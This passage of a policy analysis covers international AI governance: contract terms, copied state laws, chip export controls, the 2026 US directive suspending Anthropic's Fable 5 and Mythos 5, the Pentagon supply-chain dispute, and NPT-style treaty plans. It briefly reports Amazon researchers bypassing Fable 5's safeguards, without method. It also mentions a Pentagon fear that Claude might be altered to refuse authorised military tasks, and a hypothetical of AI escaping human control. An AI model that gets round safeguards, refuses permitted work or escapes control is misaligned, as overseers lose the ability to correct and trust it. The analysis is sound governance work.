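Developers and cloud companies can also pass a rule on through their contracts. Suppose a law requires a developer to stop its models from helping people make biological weapons. The developer forbids this in its usage policy. A software firm that builds a chemistry assistant on the model has to accept the policy and impose it on its own customers. The developer automatically checks the questions that reach its servers. If it finds a breach, it can refuse to answer, warn the software firm or end the firm's access. A chemist in Brazil who uses the assistant is then subject to a rule made by California or the European Union, although neither has authority over that chemist.

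Siegmann and Anderljung expected some developers to go further and design their models so that products built on them would meet EU requirements by default. This is more reliable than a contract because the customer doesn't have to read or obey anything. The AI Act also requires model developers to give technical information to businesses that build on their models. This helps those businesses meet their own duties but doesn't oblige them to be careful.

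A contractual term works only if the supplier can notice a breach and the customer would be hurt by losing the service. Suppose a customer would gain $200,000 by breaking a term and lose $1 million if the supplier cut it off. If the supplier catches one breach in ten, the expected loss is only $100,000, so breaking the term is profitable. It becomes unprofitable if the supplier catches three in ten, because the expected loss rises to $300,000. But if the customer could switch to an equally good supplier for $50,000, its expected loss would be at most $15,000, and it would profit from the breach at either rate.

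Microsoft's dispute with an Israeli military unit in 2025 shows both problems. Microsoft's terms forbid using its cloud for mass surveillance of civilians. It disabled some of the unit's services in September, but only after *The Guardian* reported that the unit was using the cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft does not normally look at what its customers store, so it depended on journalists to find the breach. *The Guardian* also reported that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon, where the surveillance could continue.

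Lawmakers could require cloud companies to watch for dangerous AI projects, but they have mostly chosen not to. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine sets of rules for frontier AI: six American state bills, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, commitments that companies made in Seoul in 2024, and a proposal by Anthropic. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have made operators of large computing clusters check who their customers were. The laws that California and New York later passed put duties only on developers, and EU legislators never seriously considered extending such duties to computing providers. Cloud companies therefore still largely decide for themselves what to ask of their AI customers.

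Suppliers can use the same contracts to deny access to a model, though this does not make the excluded companies more careful. Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models does not grant rights to people living in the EU or to companies based there, although Europeans may use products that others build with the models. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies whose majority owners are based in China from using its models, wherever those companies operate.

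### Shared standards and copied laws

A company that already follows a strict rule abroad has a reason to want the same rule at home, because the rule would then also bind rivals that don't sell abroad. The Network Law Review describes this lobbying as an important part of the Brussels effect. Siegmann and Anderljung add that governments may copy a foreign law because they think it is good, because an international body has adopted it, or because a trade agreement rewards them for it. They also raise the possibility of a "California effect", in which a state's AI rules influence federal law.

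Something like this has happened among American states. In the Carnegie report *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues credit SB 53 with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. CSIS finds that frontier AI rules agree on four measures: writing a safety framework and keeping it up to date, publishing at least a redacted version, assessing whether models have dangerous abilities, and taking steps to reduce the risks. Nearly all also require developers to protect model weights.

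The rules differ more in what they cover. By CSIS's count of Epoch AI's public estimates, three models were above the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP in May 2026, and about fifteen more were above only the EU's threshold of 10^25. The American bills mostly cover the same catastrophic risks as California's SB 53, while the EU's code adds risks to society, such as large-scale manipulation. If a model helped run a huge disinformation campaign that killed nobody and damaged no property, its developer might have to answer for this in Europe but not under SB 53.

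Reporting deadlines also differ. The EU's code allows two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to people, property or the environment. California generally allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat of death or serious injury.

Despite these differences, if every jurisdiction requires a safety framework and a risk assessment, a developer can write one set of documents, use it everywhere, and add whatever a particular regulator asks for. Agreement on procedure therefore makes it cheaper to run one global compliance programme, even when governments disagree about which risks matter.

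CSIS thinks this agreement probably came from "coevolution" rather than a Brussels effect. President Biden's 2023 order came before the AI Act was finished, and its compute threshold became a reference point for both EU negotiators and American states. Some of the same people were also involved in several of the rules. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, publicly supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU's code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was vice-chair of another of the code's groups and co-wrote the report that California commissioned after the veto. Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI commented on drafts on both sides of the Atlantic. CSIS notes that people from the Global South were largely absent from the process.

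The companies' part in this process makes it hard to tell who is influencing whom. CSIS cites a 2025 Oxford study that found that developers' own safety frameworks closely matched the EU's code. The code may have changed what developers do, but it is at least as likely that its drafters borrowed from the developers, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks before work on the code began. If so, the leaders can follow the code mostly by keeping promises they had already made, and it matters more for developers that had promised less.

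States have also tended to copy the weaker rules. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, and none of the newer state bills CSIS examined includes this. Legislators added outside evaluations to the California and New York bills and then removed them, but Illinois kept them in its bill. CSIS describes the most widely accepted measures as a minimum common denominator. Published frameworks can also spread faster than the practices they describe. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 safety index, which CSIS cites, found that only three of seven developers reported substantive tests for abilities that could help with biological or cyber terrorism.

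### Control over chips and the machines that make them

Cutting off supply at a chokepoint requires cooperation only from suppliers, whereas all the routes so far require some from the companies involved. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares AI's supply chain with that of nuclear materials. Each item the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

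In Farrell and Newman's theory of weaponised interdependence, a state can exploit a hub in two ways. It can watch who deals with whom through the hub, which they call the panopticon effect, and it can shut an opponent out, which they call the chokepoint effect. Export licensing allows both, because an exporter has to tell the government who the buyer is before it decides whether to allow the sale.

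No single country controls every step in making an AI chip. The United States has Nvidia and leading suppliers of chip design software and of equipment for etching, depositing and inspecting materials. Japan's Tokyo Electron dominates the market for machines that coat silicon wafers with light-sensitive chemicals. The Netherlands has ASML, and Taiwan has TSMC. Under its foreign direct product rule, the US can require a licence for goods made abroad with American technology. TSMC relies on American tools, so the US government can forbid it to make certain chips for Chinese customers. Taiwan also has its own controls, and added Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC to its list of restricted buyers in June 2025.

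ASML's machines also contain American parts, but the US government has preferred to persuade the Dutch government to restrict their export. The Netherlands has never allowed ASML to ship an EUV machine to China. The main controls on China since 2022 have developed as follows.

| Date | Control | Response |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | The US requires licences for the fastest AI chips and for advanced chipmaking tools | Nvidia designs the A800 and H800 to stay within the limits |
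| July to September 2023 | Japan restricts 23 types of chipmaking equipment, and the Netherlands restricts ASML's more advanced DUV machines | Chinese chipmakers buy machines while they can, and supply about half of ASML's machine sales in early 2024 |
| October 2023 | The US extends its limits to the A800 and H800 | Nvidia designs the slower H20 |
| December 2024 | The US restricts the fast memory that AI chips need, and blacklists 140 more companies and other bodies | Chinese memory makers work on their own version |
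| April to August 2025 | The US stops sales of the H20, then allows them in return for 15% of the revenue | Chinese authorities discourage companies from buying it |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | The US decides to consider sales of the more powerful H200 case by case, and to take a 25% cut | Chinese authorities allow only some purchases |

The first rule shows how hard it is to define a dangerous chip in law. It applied to chips that both calculated quickly and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia reduced the exchange speed to 400 gigabytes a second and left the calculating speed alone. The US government then dropped the exchange-speed test. Nvidia's next design, the H20, calculates at only about 15% of the H100's speed but reads from its memory faster, so it is poor for training and quite good for answering users' questions. The H200 calculates as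 fast as the H100, so one is worth six to seven H20s for training.

By 2026 the US had loosened its policy on chips. It had gone from banning the H20 to considering the sale of a much better chip, although the January rule limited exports to China to half the volume sold to American customers. Restrictions on chipmaking machines have been steadier and have probably mattered more to China's ability to make its own chips. In late 2026 China was still well behind ASML in lithography.

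### How much the controls have achieved

China has just over 5% of the world's AI computing power, by Epoch AI's estimate. That small share is consistent with the controls having a large effect, but there are other possible causes. American companies have spent far more on data centres than Chinese ones, and China's government has discouraged purchases of some chips. Still, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. This is only one executive's view, but he had little reason to flatter American policy.

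Smuggling has reduced the effect of export controls on AI chips. Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody can tell from court cases how many shipments the authorities miss. If all 140,000 chips were H100s, they would provide slightly more computing power than Huawei shipped in the last quarter of 2025, but less than 5% of what Nvidia shipped in that quarter. Chinese companies can also rent computing power in other countries, often legally.

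China's chip production has grown more slowly than its publicity suggests. In 2023 SMIC made an advanced phone chip for Huawei with older DUV machines, which have to print the finest patterns in several passes. This is slower and wastes more chips. Huawei also obtained a large number of AI chip components from TSMC through an intermediary, until TSMC stopped supplying that customer in 2024. Even so, Huawei shipped only about 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia at the end of 2025. The export controls may be increasing Chinese investment in substitutes, since Chinese chipmakers now have customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, but so far this has not made up for the lost supply.

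The effect on models has been smaller than the effect on chips. Korinek and Vipra cite fourfold annual growth in the compute used for leading models. At that rate, a developer with a tenth as much compute as its rivals would be about 1.7 years behind them if ability depended only on compute, because 4^1.7 is roughly 10. Epoch AI considers DeepSeek's models closer to the frontier than this calculation would suggest. Better methods, distillation and concentrating scarce chips on a few training runs can partly make up for having less compute. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, the chip Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 rule, so V3's success partly reflects a gap in that rule. Having fewer chips may hurt more when a company has to serve hundreds of millions of users or run thousands of experiments.

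The United States also depends on China, which refines most of the world's rare earth metals. Manufacturers need these metals for magnets, chip equipment and weapons. In October 2025 China announced broad new controls on exporting them, and a month later the two governments suspended some of their measures against each other. Each new US restriction on chips may therefore bring retaliation as well as lost sales, and that threat limits how far the United States can use its position.

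### Safety practices and withheld capability

American export controls on chips depend mainly on where the buyer is and what the chip can do, not on how carefully the buyer develops AI, so a Chinese developer doesn't gain access to the chips by testing its models for dangerous abilities. They may still reduce risk by leaving a potentially careless developer with less computing power, but the developer learns nothing about safety from them. The controls could even make it less careful, if it cuts back on testing to save scarce chips.

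A safety practice spreads most reliably when a developer sells the same model everywhere, provided the practice is part of the model or of how the developer trains and protects it. Contracts can extend rules to many more users, but only while the supplier can see what those users do. Safety frameworks have spread quickly among American states through copied laws, but there is less evidence that these laws have changed what developers do. None of these routes has much effect on companies that use their own models and sell only at home, as much of China's AI industry does.

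Governments could spread safety practices by making access to advanced chips conditional on them. Belfield proposes letting a company build up a large stock of these chips only if it accepts oversight of its training runs. He would extend this to countries through a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which a state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation. He acknowledges that the case for such schemes would weaken if developers learned to train frontier models with much less computing power or across many sites.

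The scheme would also require the United States to sell chips to a rival that met the conditions. It now restricts chip sales partly to stay ahead of China, so Chinese officials would have good reason to doubt that better safety rules would get them more chips.

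## What happened when the US government restricted a single developer in 2026?

Until June 2026, American export controls on AI covered almost entirely chips and the machines that make them. The Commerce Department then applied the controls to two finished models from one company, Anthropic. The episode lasted less than three weeks, but it is an unusually direct test of how much control a government can gain over a leading developer, and how quickly.

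### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale with strong safeguards against misuse. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Three days later the government wanted both models withdrawn. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official describes hours of unsuccessful talks that Friday, and an Anthropic source describes a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter, whose text Bloomberg (2026) obtained, required Anthropic to get a licence before supplying either model to any foreign country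 or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was.

Under the export rules, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident of the United States. This definition covered some of Anthropic's own employees. Americans could legally have kept using the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., but Anthropic's older models stayed available.

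On 26 June Lutnick let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. DW cites a letter, seen by Reuters, in which Lutnick linked the decision to Anthropic's promises, including one to detect and address security risks proactively. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a longer list. The company would:

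- give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards
- tell them quickly about serious weaknesses
- provide staff and computing power for joint research
- work towards a voluntary security standard for all frontier developers.

### Recklessness or a misunderstanding?

Officials and Anthropic both trace the directive to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The government and the company disagree about how serious the bypass was and how Anthropic responded.

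A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic had not taken the problem seriously enough (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused (Fortune, 2026). Another White House official, quoted by the privacy association IAPP, called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported a further concern that China might gain access to Mythos.

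Anthropic called the directive a misunderstanding. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter did not explain the security concern, that officials had given only verbal evidence, and that the weakness was narrow. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything. Anthropic later tested other models and found several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, that could match what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. It still added a filter, which it says stops the reported method more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless programming requests.

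Anthropic's findings are more specific than anything officials have said in public, but the company was judging its own product. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When asked who had done the analysis, he named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's testing body, according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers considered both its old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The department and Anthropic could both be right, since even a very good safeguard may be inadequate for a very dangerous model. But without the government's analysis, outsiders can't tell whether officials enforced a demanding standard or overreacted to a minor flaw.

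### A private letter with immediate effect

The department used an "is informed" letter, which can privately tell one company that it needs a licence, starting immediately. The department normally makes export rules by publishing them, often after inviting comments. It had often sent such letters to chip companies about particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented, because it covered every foreign national in the world.

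Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first lets the government place temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second lets it require licences where an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The second is an odd basis for blocking civilian chatbot users in countries such as Canada.

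It is also unclear whether someone who uses a model over the internet has received an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that probably nothing has been exported, because the user receives an answer but not the model's weights or code. The department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought the department lacked this power.

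The government's best reply is that foreign rivals could use the answers for distillation. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares this with compiled software, which skilled engineers can sometimes turn back into source code. Yet the export rules let companies share compiled software with foreigners inside the United States. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) is more sympathetic to the government and suggests that some answers could themselves count as controlled technology if they contained information needed for a cyberattack. That would justify blocking those answers, but to justify blocking every answer, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous ones from the rest.

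No court has settled these questions. Legion, an American legal software company with employees in Canada, sued the US government on 23 June. It said each day without Fable 5 was eroding its ability to survive, Thubron reported in *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*. Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

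Anthropic had little chance to object before the directive took effect. Kessler confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, did not have to approve the directive. Afterwards Anthropic could apply for a licence, but the department that issued the directive would decide whether to grant it.

### Who bore the cost

American customers lost access to Fable 5 along with foreign ones, although the government had no objection to Americans using it. Anthropic said the model was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The company also lost sales as it prepared to list on the stock market. It had filed confidentially earlier that month, after investors valued it at $965 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, thought the directive might make investors doubt that Anthropic could stay at the frontier.

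CEPA argues that the shutdown hurt the people who defend computer systems, angered Europeans and helped Chinese competitors. The harm to defenders is easy to understand, because engineers who repair flaws need the same ability to find them that attackers do. It is harder to know how much Chinese developers gained in 18 days, though a longer ban would have given foreign customers more reason to switch.

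For two weeks, Anthropic's foreign researchers could not legally work with the company's newest models. Rozenshtein notes that such controls might exclude some of the people needed to fix the problem. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry quoted by Kahn, expected Chinese-born researchers to leave American companies because of the directive. Dean Ball, who had co-written the case for entity-based regulation, pointed out that the same administration was willing to sell advanced chips to China while it denied Britain the best models.

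### The Pentagon's earlier dispute

Anthropic was already fighting the government over a different restriction. The company let the military use Claude, but its contracts ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted suppliers to accept "all lawful uses". He gave Amodei until 27 February to agree, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), and Anthropic refused the day before.

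President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon gave its staff up to 180 days to remove Claude. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the government had also banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military.

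Hegseth had relied on two statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. On 27 August Lin ruled for the company on all but one of its claims. She found that the designation under one statute was unconstitutional retaliation based on an "empty invocation of national security", a phrase quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled the opposite way under the other statute, by two votes to one. The law defines a supply-chain risk partly as the danger that someone will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system to disrupt or deny its use. Anthropic argued that this meant hostile acts, such as foreign spying, but the majority held that motive was irrelevant. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to prevent it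 from performing military tasks that officials considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had aimed the law at deceptive and subversive acts.

CCIA, a technology industry group, warns that under the majority's reading, an openly negotiated contract term can make a supplier a security risk. This matters for targeted regulation because developers use such terms to pass safety rules on to their customers, and a developer now has reason to worry about enforcing them against the Pentagon. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. The court had not decided whether to grant one by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case.

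| | Supply-chain designation | Export controls |
|---|---|---|
| Government's role | Customer | Regulator |
| Stated concern | Anthropic might block military uses | Foreigners might misuse the models |
| Time allowed | Up to 180 days | None |
| Anthropic's response | Kept its terms and sued | Complied and promised closer cooperation |
| Result in court | One ruling for each side, with a rehearing request pending in November | No ruling |

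The public evidence does not show that the June directive was further punishment for Anthropic's February refusal, though a wish to retaliate may have made officials more willing to act. Some people did see it as punishment, and Hegseth encouraged this view by celebrating the controls online as proof that he had been right to remove Anthropic from the Pentagon. The government also reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. But the warning came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic with little to gain from hurting it, and Lutnick lifted the controls within three weeks, while the Pentagon dispute continued. Sacks denied any connection between the directive and the dispute.

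### Voluntary review, with a threat behind it

President Trump had already ordered a gentler procedure. An executive order he signed on 2 June told agencies to set up a voluntary system for reviewing frontier models before release. Developers could give officials access up to 30 days in advance, and the two sides would choose trusted partners to receive the model early. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* points out that the White House expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing in this order, ten days before Anthropic received its letter. Fox Business's sources say officials had told Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the order's first test.

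Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed in August 2024 to give CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, access to major new models before and after release. The agreements did not let CAISI block a release. Anthropic says that the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute were among those who spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards before launch. This early testing did not prevent a shutdown three days after release.

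After June, it became harder to tell whether review was voluntary or compulsory. In a post quoted by Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", although no statute requires his approval. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next developer come forward if the system was voluntary. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to restrict their models.

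At least one other developer had already limited a release. Mayer Brown reports that on 26 June the developer gave its newest models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The developer said officials had requested this and that it expected a broader launch within weeks. No order compelled the company to agree, so neither it nor its customers had a decision to appeal.

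### How much control did the government gain?

The government got what it wanted from Anthropic less than five hours after the letter arrived. This was possible partly because Fable 5 was a closed model, which Anthropic could withdraw everywhere at once.

The R Street Institute argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint. For a closed model, the developer's servers can serve that purpose. Officials did not have to track copies of Fable 5 because Anthropic cut off users itself. They could make the model unavailable, but they could not achieve the narrower result their letter called for, which was to exclude foreigners without affecting Americans.

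If Anthropic's tests are right, the directive also took Fable 5 off the market without removing the danger officials cited, because anyone who wanted the ability in Amazon's report could get it from GPT-5.5 or from a Chinese developer that Lutnick had no power to shut down. The directive may have done more to limit abilities that only Mythos had. The case for irreplaceability, the premise that others can't quickly take the target's place, looks strongest there. An 18-day suspension would matter a good deal if it gave defenders time to repair software before attackers had an equally capable model.

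There is only weak evidence that rivals changed their conduct. The limited release on 26 June looks like an effect of the action against Anthropic, since it came two weeks later and followed a request from the same government. But the developer behind it also said it was working with officials on the executive order, and it might have limited the release even if Lutnick had never written to Anthropic. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have joined Anthropic in drafting a common way to judge weaknesses in safeguards, but all three are partners in Anthropic's cybersecurity programme, so their involvement doesn't show that competitors in general became more careful.

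Rivals could respond more easily if they knew what triggered the directive. Suppose an 18-day shutdown would cost a developer $300 million, and a month of early government access would cost it $30 million. Early access is worth paying for if it lowers the chance of a shutdown by more than ten percentage points. If the government published its criteria, the developer could test its model against them and estimate the reduction. Otherwise, it knows only that Anthropic cooperated with government testers before release and its model was shut down anyway. It might cooperate much more, or spend the money on lobbyists instead.

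Anthropic and its partners are drafting one possible set of criteria. It would score a weakness on four points: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. Evidence that older models could do the same thing would lower the score on the first point. Officials may be reluctant to adopt a scale written by the companies being judged, but they could publish their own. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could define the abilities that concern it and put them on a public control list, which would apply to every developer.

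The arguments for keeping some discretion are that a fixed list goes out of date, attackers might learn from a detailed one what to look for, and there may be no time for a hearing in an emergency. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, sees the larger problem as a lack of intermediate remedies. With a graduated set of powers, officials might have ordered Anthropic to block one kind of request for a week while CAISI examined Amazon's report. The suspension power in the FRONTIER Act would at least depend on a warning from a licensed verifier. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models under a fair and transparent law, but complained that Lutnick had used the power without such a law.

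## Could the United States and China set limits for the rest of the world?

The US government could make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 within hours, but it had no such power over developers in China. Nearly all frontier developers are in one of these two countries, so a US-China agreement could cover those the US government cannot control alone.

### The case for starting with two

Neither government is likely to hold back its own companies while the other's race ahead. Both might accept a limit if they thought the race dangerous even for the winner. Suppose a government values winning at 100 and a mutual limit at 60, and would lose 500 if its AI escaped human control. If the chance of losing control is 5%, a certain win is worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 500 = 70, so the government would rather win. At 10%, a win is worth only 40, and the government prefers the limit. These numbers are only illustrative,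 but they show how much the choice depends on each government's estimate of the risk. A government that put the risk at 5% would have a reason to sign the agreement and then cheat, so the other would insist on inspections.

The two governments could then bring in other countries. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, expect nearly all other states to follow a coalition led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. The coalition could offer security and access to computing, and impose sanctions on states that refused to join. It would have to act fairly quickly, since MIRI's team thinks other countries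 would catch up within a couple of years if only the two leaders stopped.

The United States and China could not do this alone, however, because they would need the other countries in the chip supply chain, such as Taiwan and the Netherlands. China would contribute mainly by restraining its own developers and stopping companies such as Huawei from selling chips to countries that stayed out.

### The nuclear precedent

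The best precedent is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of it in August 1967, during the Cold War, so hostile powers can evidently agree on limits for others.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. They promised not to help anyone else get nuclear weapons, and to negotiate in good faith towards giving up their own. The other members promised never to acquire any and to accept inspections, and in return kept the right to civilian nuclear technology. France and China did not join until 1992.

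The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out the inspections. Each country declares its nuclear material, and inspectors compare the records with what they can weigh, measure and seal. The agency monitors more than 700 declared facilities. Members may export nuclear material and equipment only if the IAEA can inspect how the buyer uses them. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten their controls.

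President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine do. South Africa dismantled its bombs before joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory. The NPT is only part of the reason, since American military protection also gave countries such as Japan and West Germany less reason to want a bomb.

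The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has also had failures. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors until after the 1991 Gulf War. The treaty also commits the five recognised nuclear states to negotiate disarmament, but all five still have their weapons more than half a century after it took effect.

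Four extra nuclear states seem tolerable compared with Kennedy's forecast. Scher and colleagues would find even one evasion of AI limits intolerable, because they regard one uncontrolled superintelligence as comparable to a full nuclear war. Someone who mainly wants to delay the spread of hacking or bioweapons abilities could accept some evasion.

The NPT also put no cap on the arsenals of the United States and the Soviet Union, which the two countries limited in separate treaties. START I, which they signed in 1991 after nine years of intermittent talks, allowed each side 6,000 deployed warheads and led to hundreds of inspections in its first few years. An AI agreement would have to restrict both the two leading countries and everyone else. If Washington and Beijing copied only the NPT, they could keep building more capable models while denying them to others, and the danger from the most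 advanced models would remain.

### Chips are not uranium

Unlike nuclear weapons, which governments own, nearly all frontier models belong to private companies, so a treaty would need domestic laws to bind those companies. Such laws are quite normal. In 1998, the US Congress passed one to make American firms comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention. But companies can obstruct a treaty. Belfield recalls that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets. AI developers that rely on secrecy would have the same fear.

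Civilian and military nuclear technology are also easier to separate than civilian and military AI. Most power stations use uranium with 3% to 5% of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, while a bomb typically needs about 90%, and an inspector can measure the difference. An AI model that helps engineers repair software may be equally good at breaking into it. Countries would also lose far more by forgoing advanced AI than they did by forgoing the bomb, because AI could improve their hospitals, factories and schools.

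Limits on AI are also harder to enforce than limits on nuclear weapons because models can be copied. Stolen uranium is a fixed amount that its owner can notice is missing and inspectors can hope to recover. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place and can make a thousand more copies. Inspectors therefore need to stop a dangerous model before its developer trains it.

Belfield argues that an "IAEA for AI" could monitor data centres, which are hard to hide, although some critics say software is too intangible to inspect. It is harder to know what the chips inside are doing, because the same chips can train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions. MIRI's team proposes giving inspectors continuous physical access until chips have built-in, tamper-resistant monitoring, which it expects will take another two to five years to develop.

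### Plans for an AI treaty

Belfield proposes four institutions, each of which builds on the one before. Countries would first strengthen their own laws to require developers to assess risks before a large training run, protect their model weights, report how they used their data centres, and pass tests before release. An International AI Agency would then turn these laws into common standards. Like the IAEA, it would promote the technology's benefits as well as check for violations. It would begin by reading what companies publish, and only later try remote monitoring and visits to data centres. The IAEA took thirteen years to agree on its model rules for inspections.

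The third institution is the Secure Chips Agreement, his plan to sell advanced chips only to certified countries. A register of these chips could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Timing a chip's reply to a coded message could also help verify its location. A signal can't travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the sender.

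Finally, the United States and its allies would train frontier models together in a public-private partnership. They would start with a pilot project, gradually absorb rival projects, and seek agreements with adversaries last. Belfield expects a joint project to be safer and more legitimate than one run by a single company or state. Chinese officials might well see the project as an alliance to win the AI race.

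Belfield thinks the agency he proposes would more likely consist of US allies than rest on an agreement between the United States and China, because of hostility between the two governments, Chinese anger at export controls and Western fears of espionage. The allies could agree sooner than the United States and China, but their rules would not bind Chinese developers, who are the closest rivals.

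Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is a much simpler draft treaty, open to any state. Members would ban civilian and military AI systems trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of California's threshold for a frontier model. They would regulate systems above 10^21 FLOP and review both numbers at least once a year. Members would report their own large stocks of chips and negotiate the creation of an inspection agency later. They would also report suspected dangerous projects to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China could each veto action against themselves.

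The draft has no penalty for staying out, so a country could refuse to join and invite developers to move there. The draft also bans developing, using or possessing systems above the cap. MIRI's team counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025. Anyone could download many of them, so no inspector could confirm that every copy was gone.

MIRI's own draft avoids this by letting people keep using existing models. It has the same cap of 10^24 FLOP on new training, and a lower cap of 10^23 FLOP on further training of existing models. Anyone who wanted to use between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The two countries would be the first members of an Executive Council, and each would have a veto over the technical body that ran the system. Other powerful states might join the council later.

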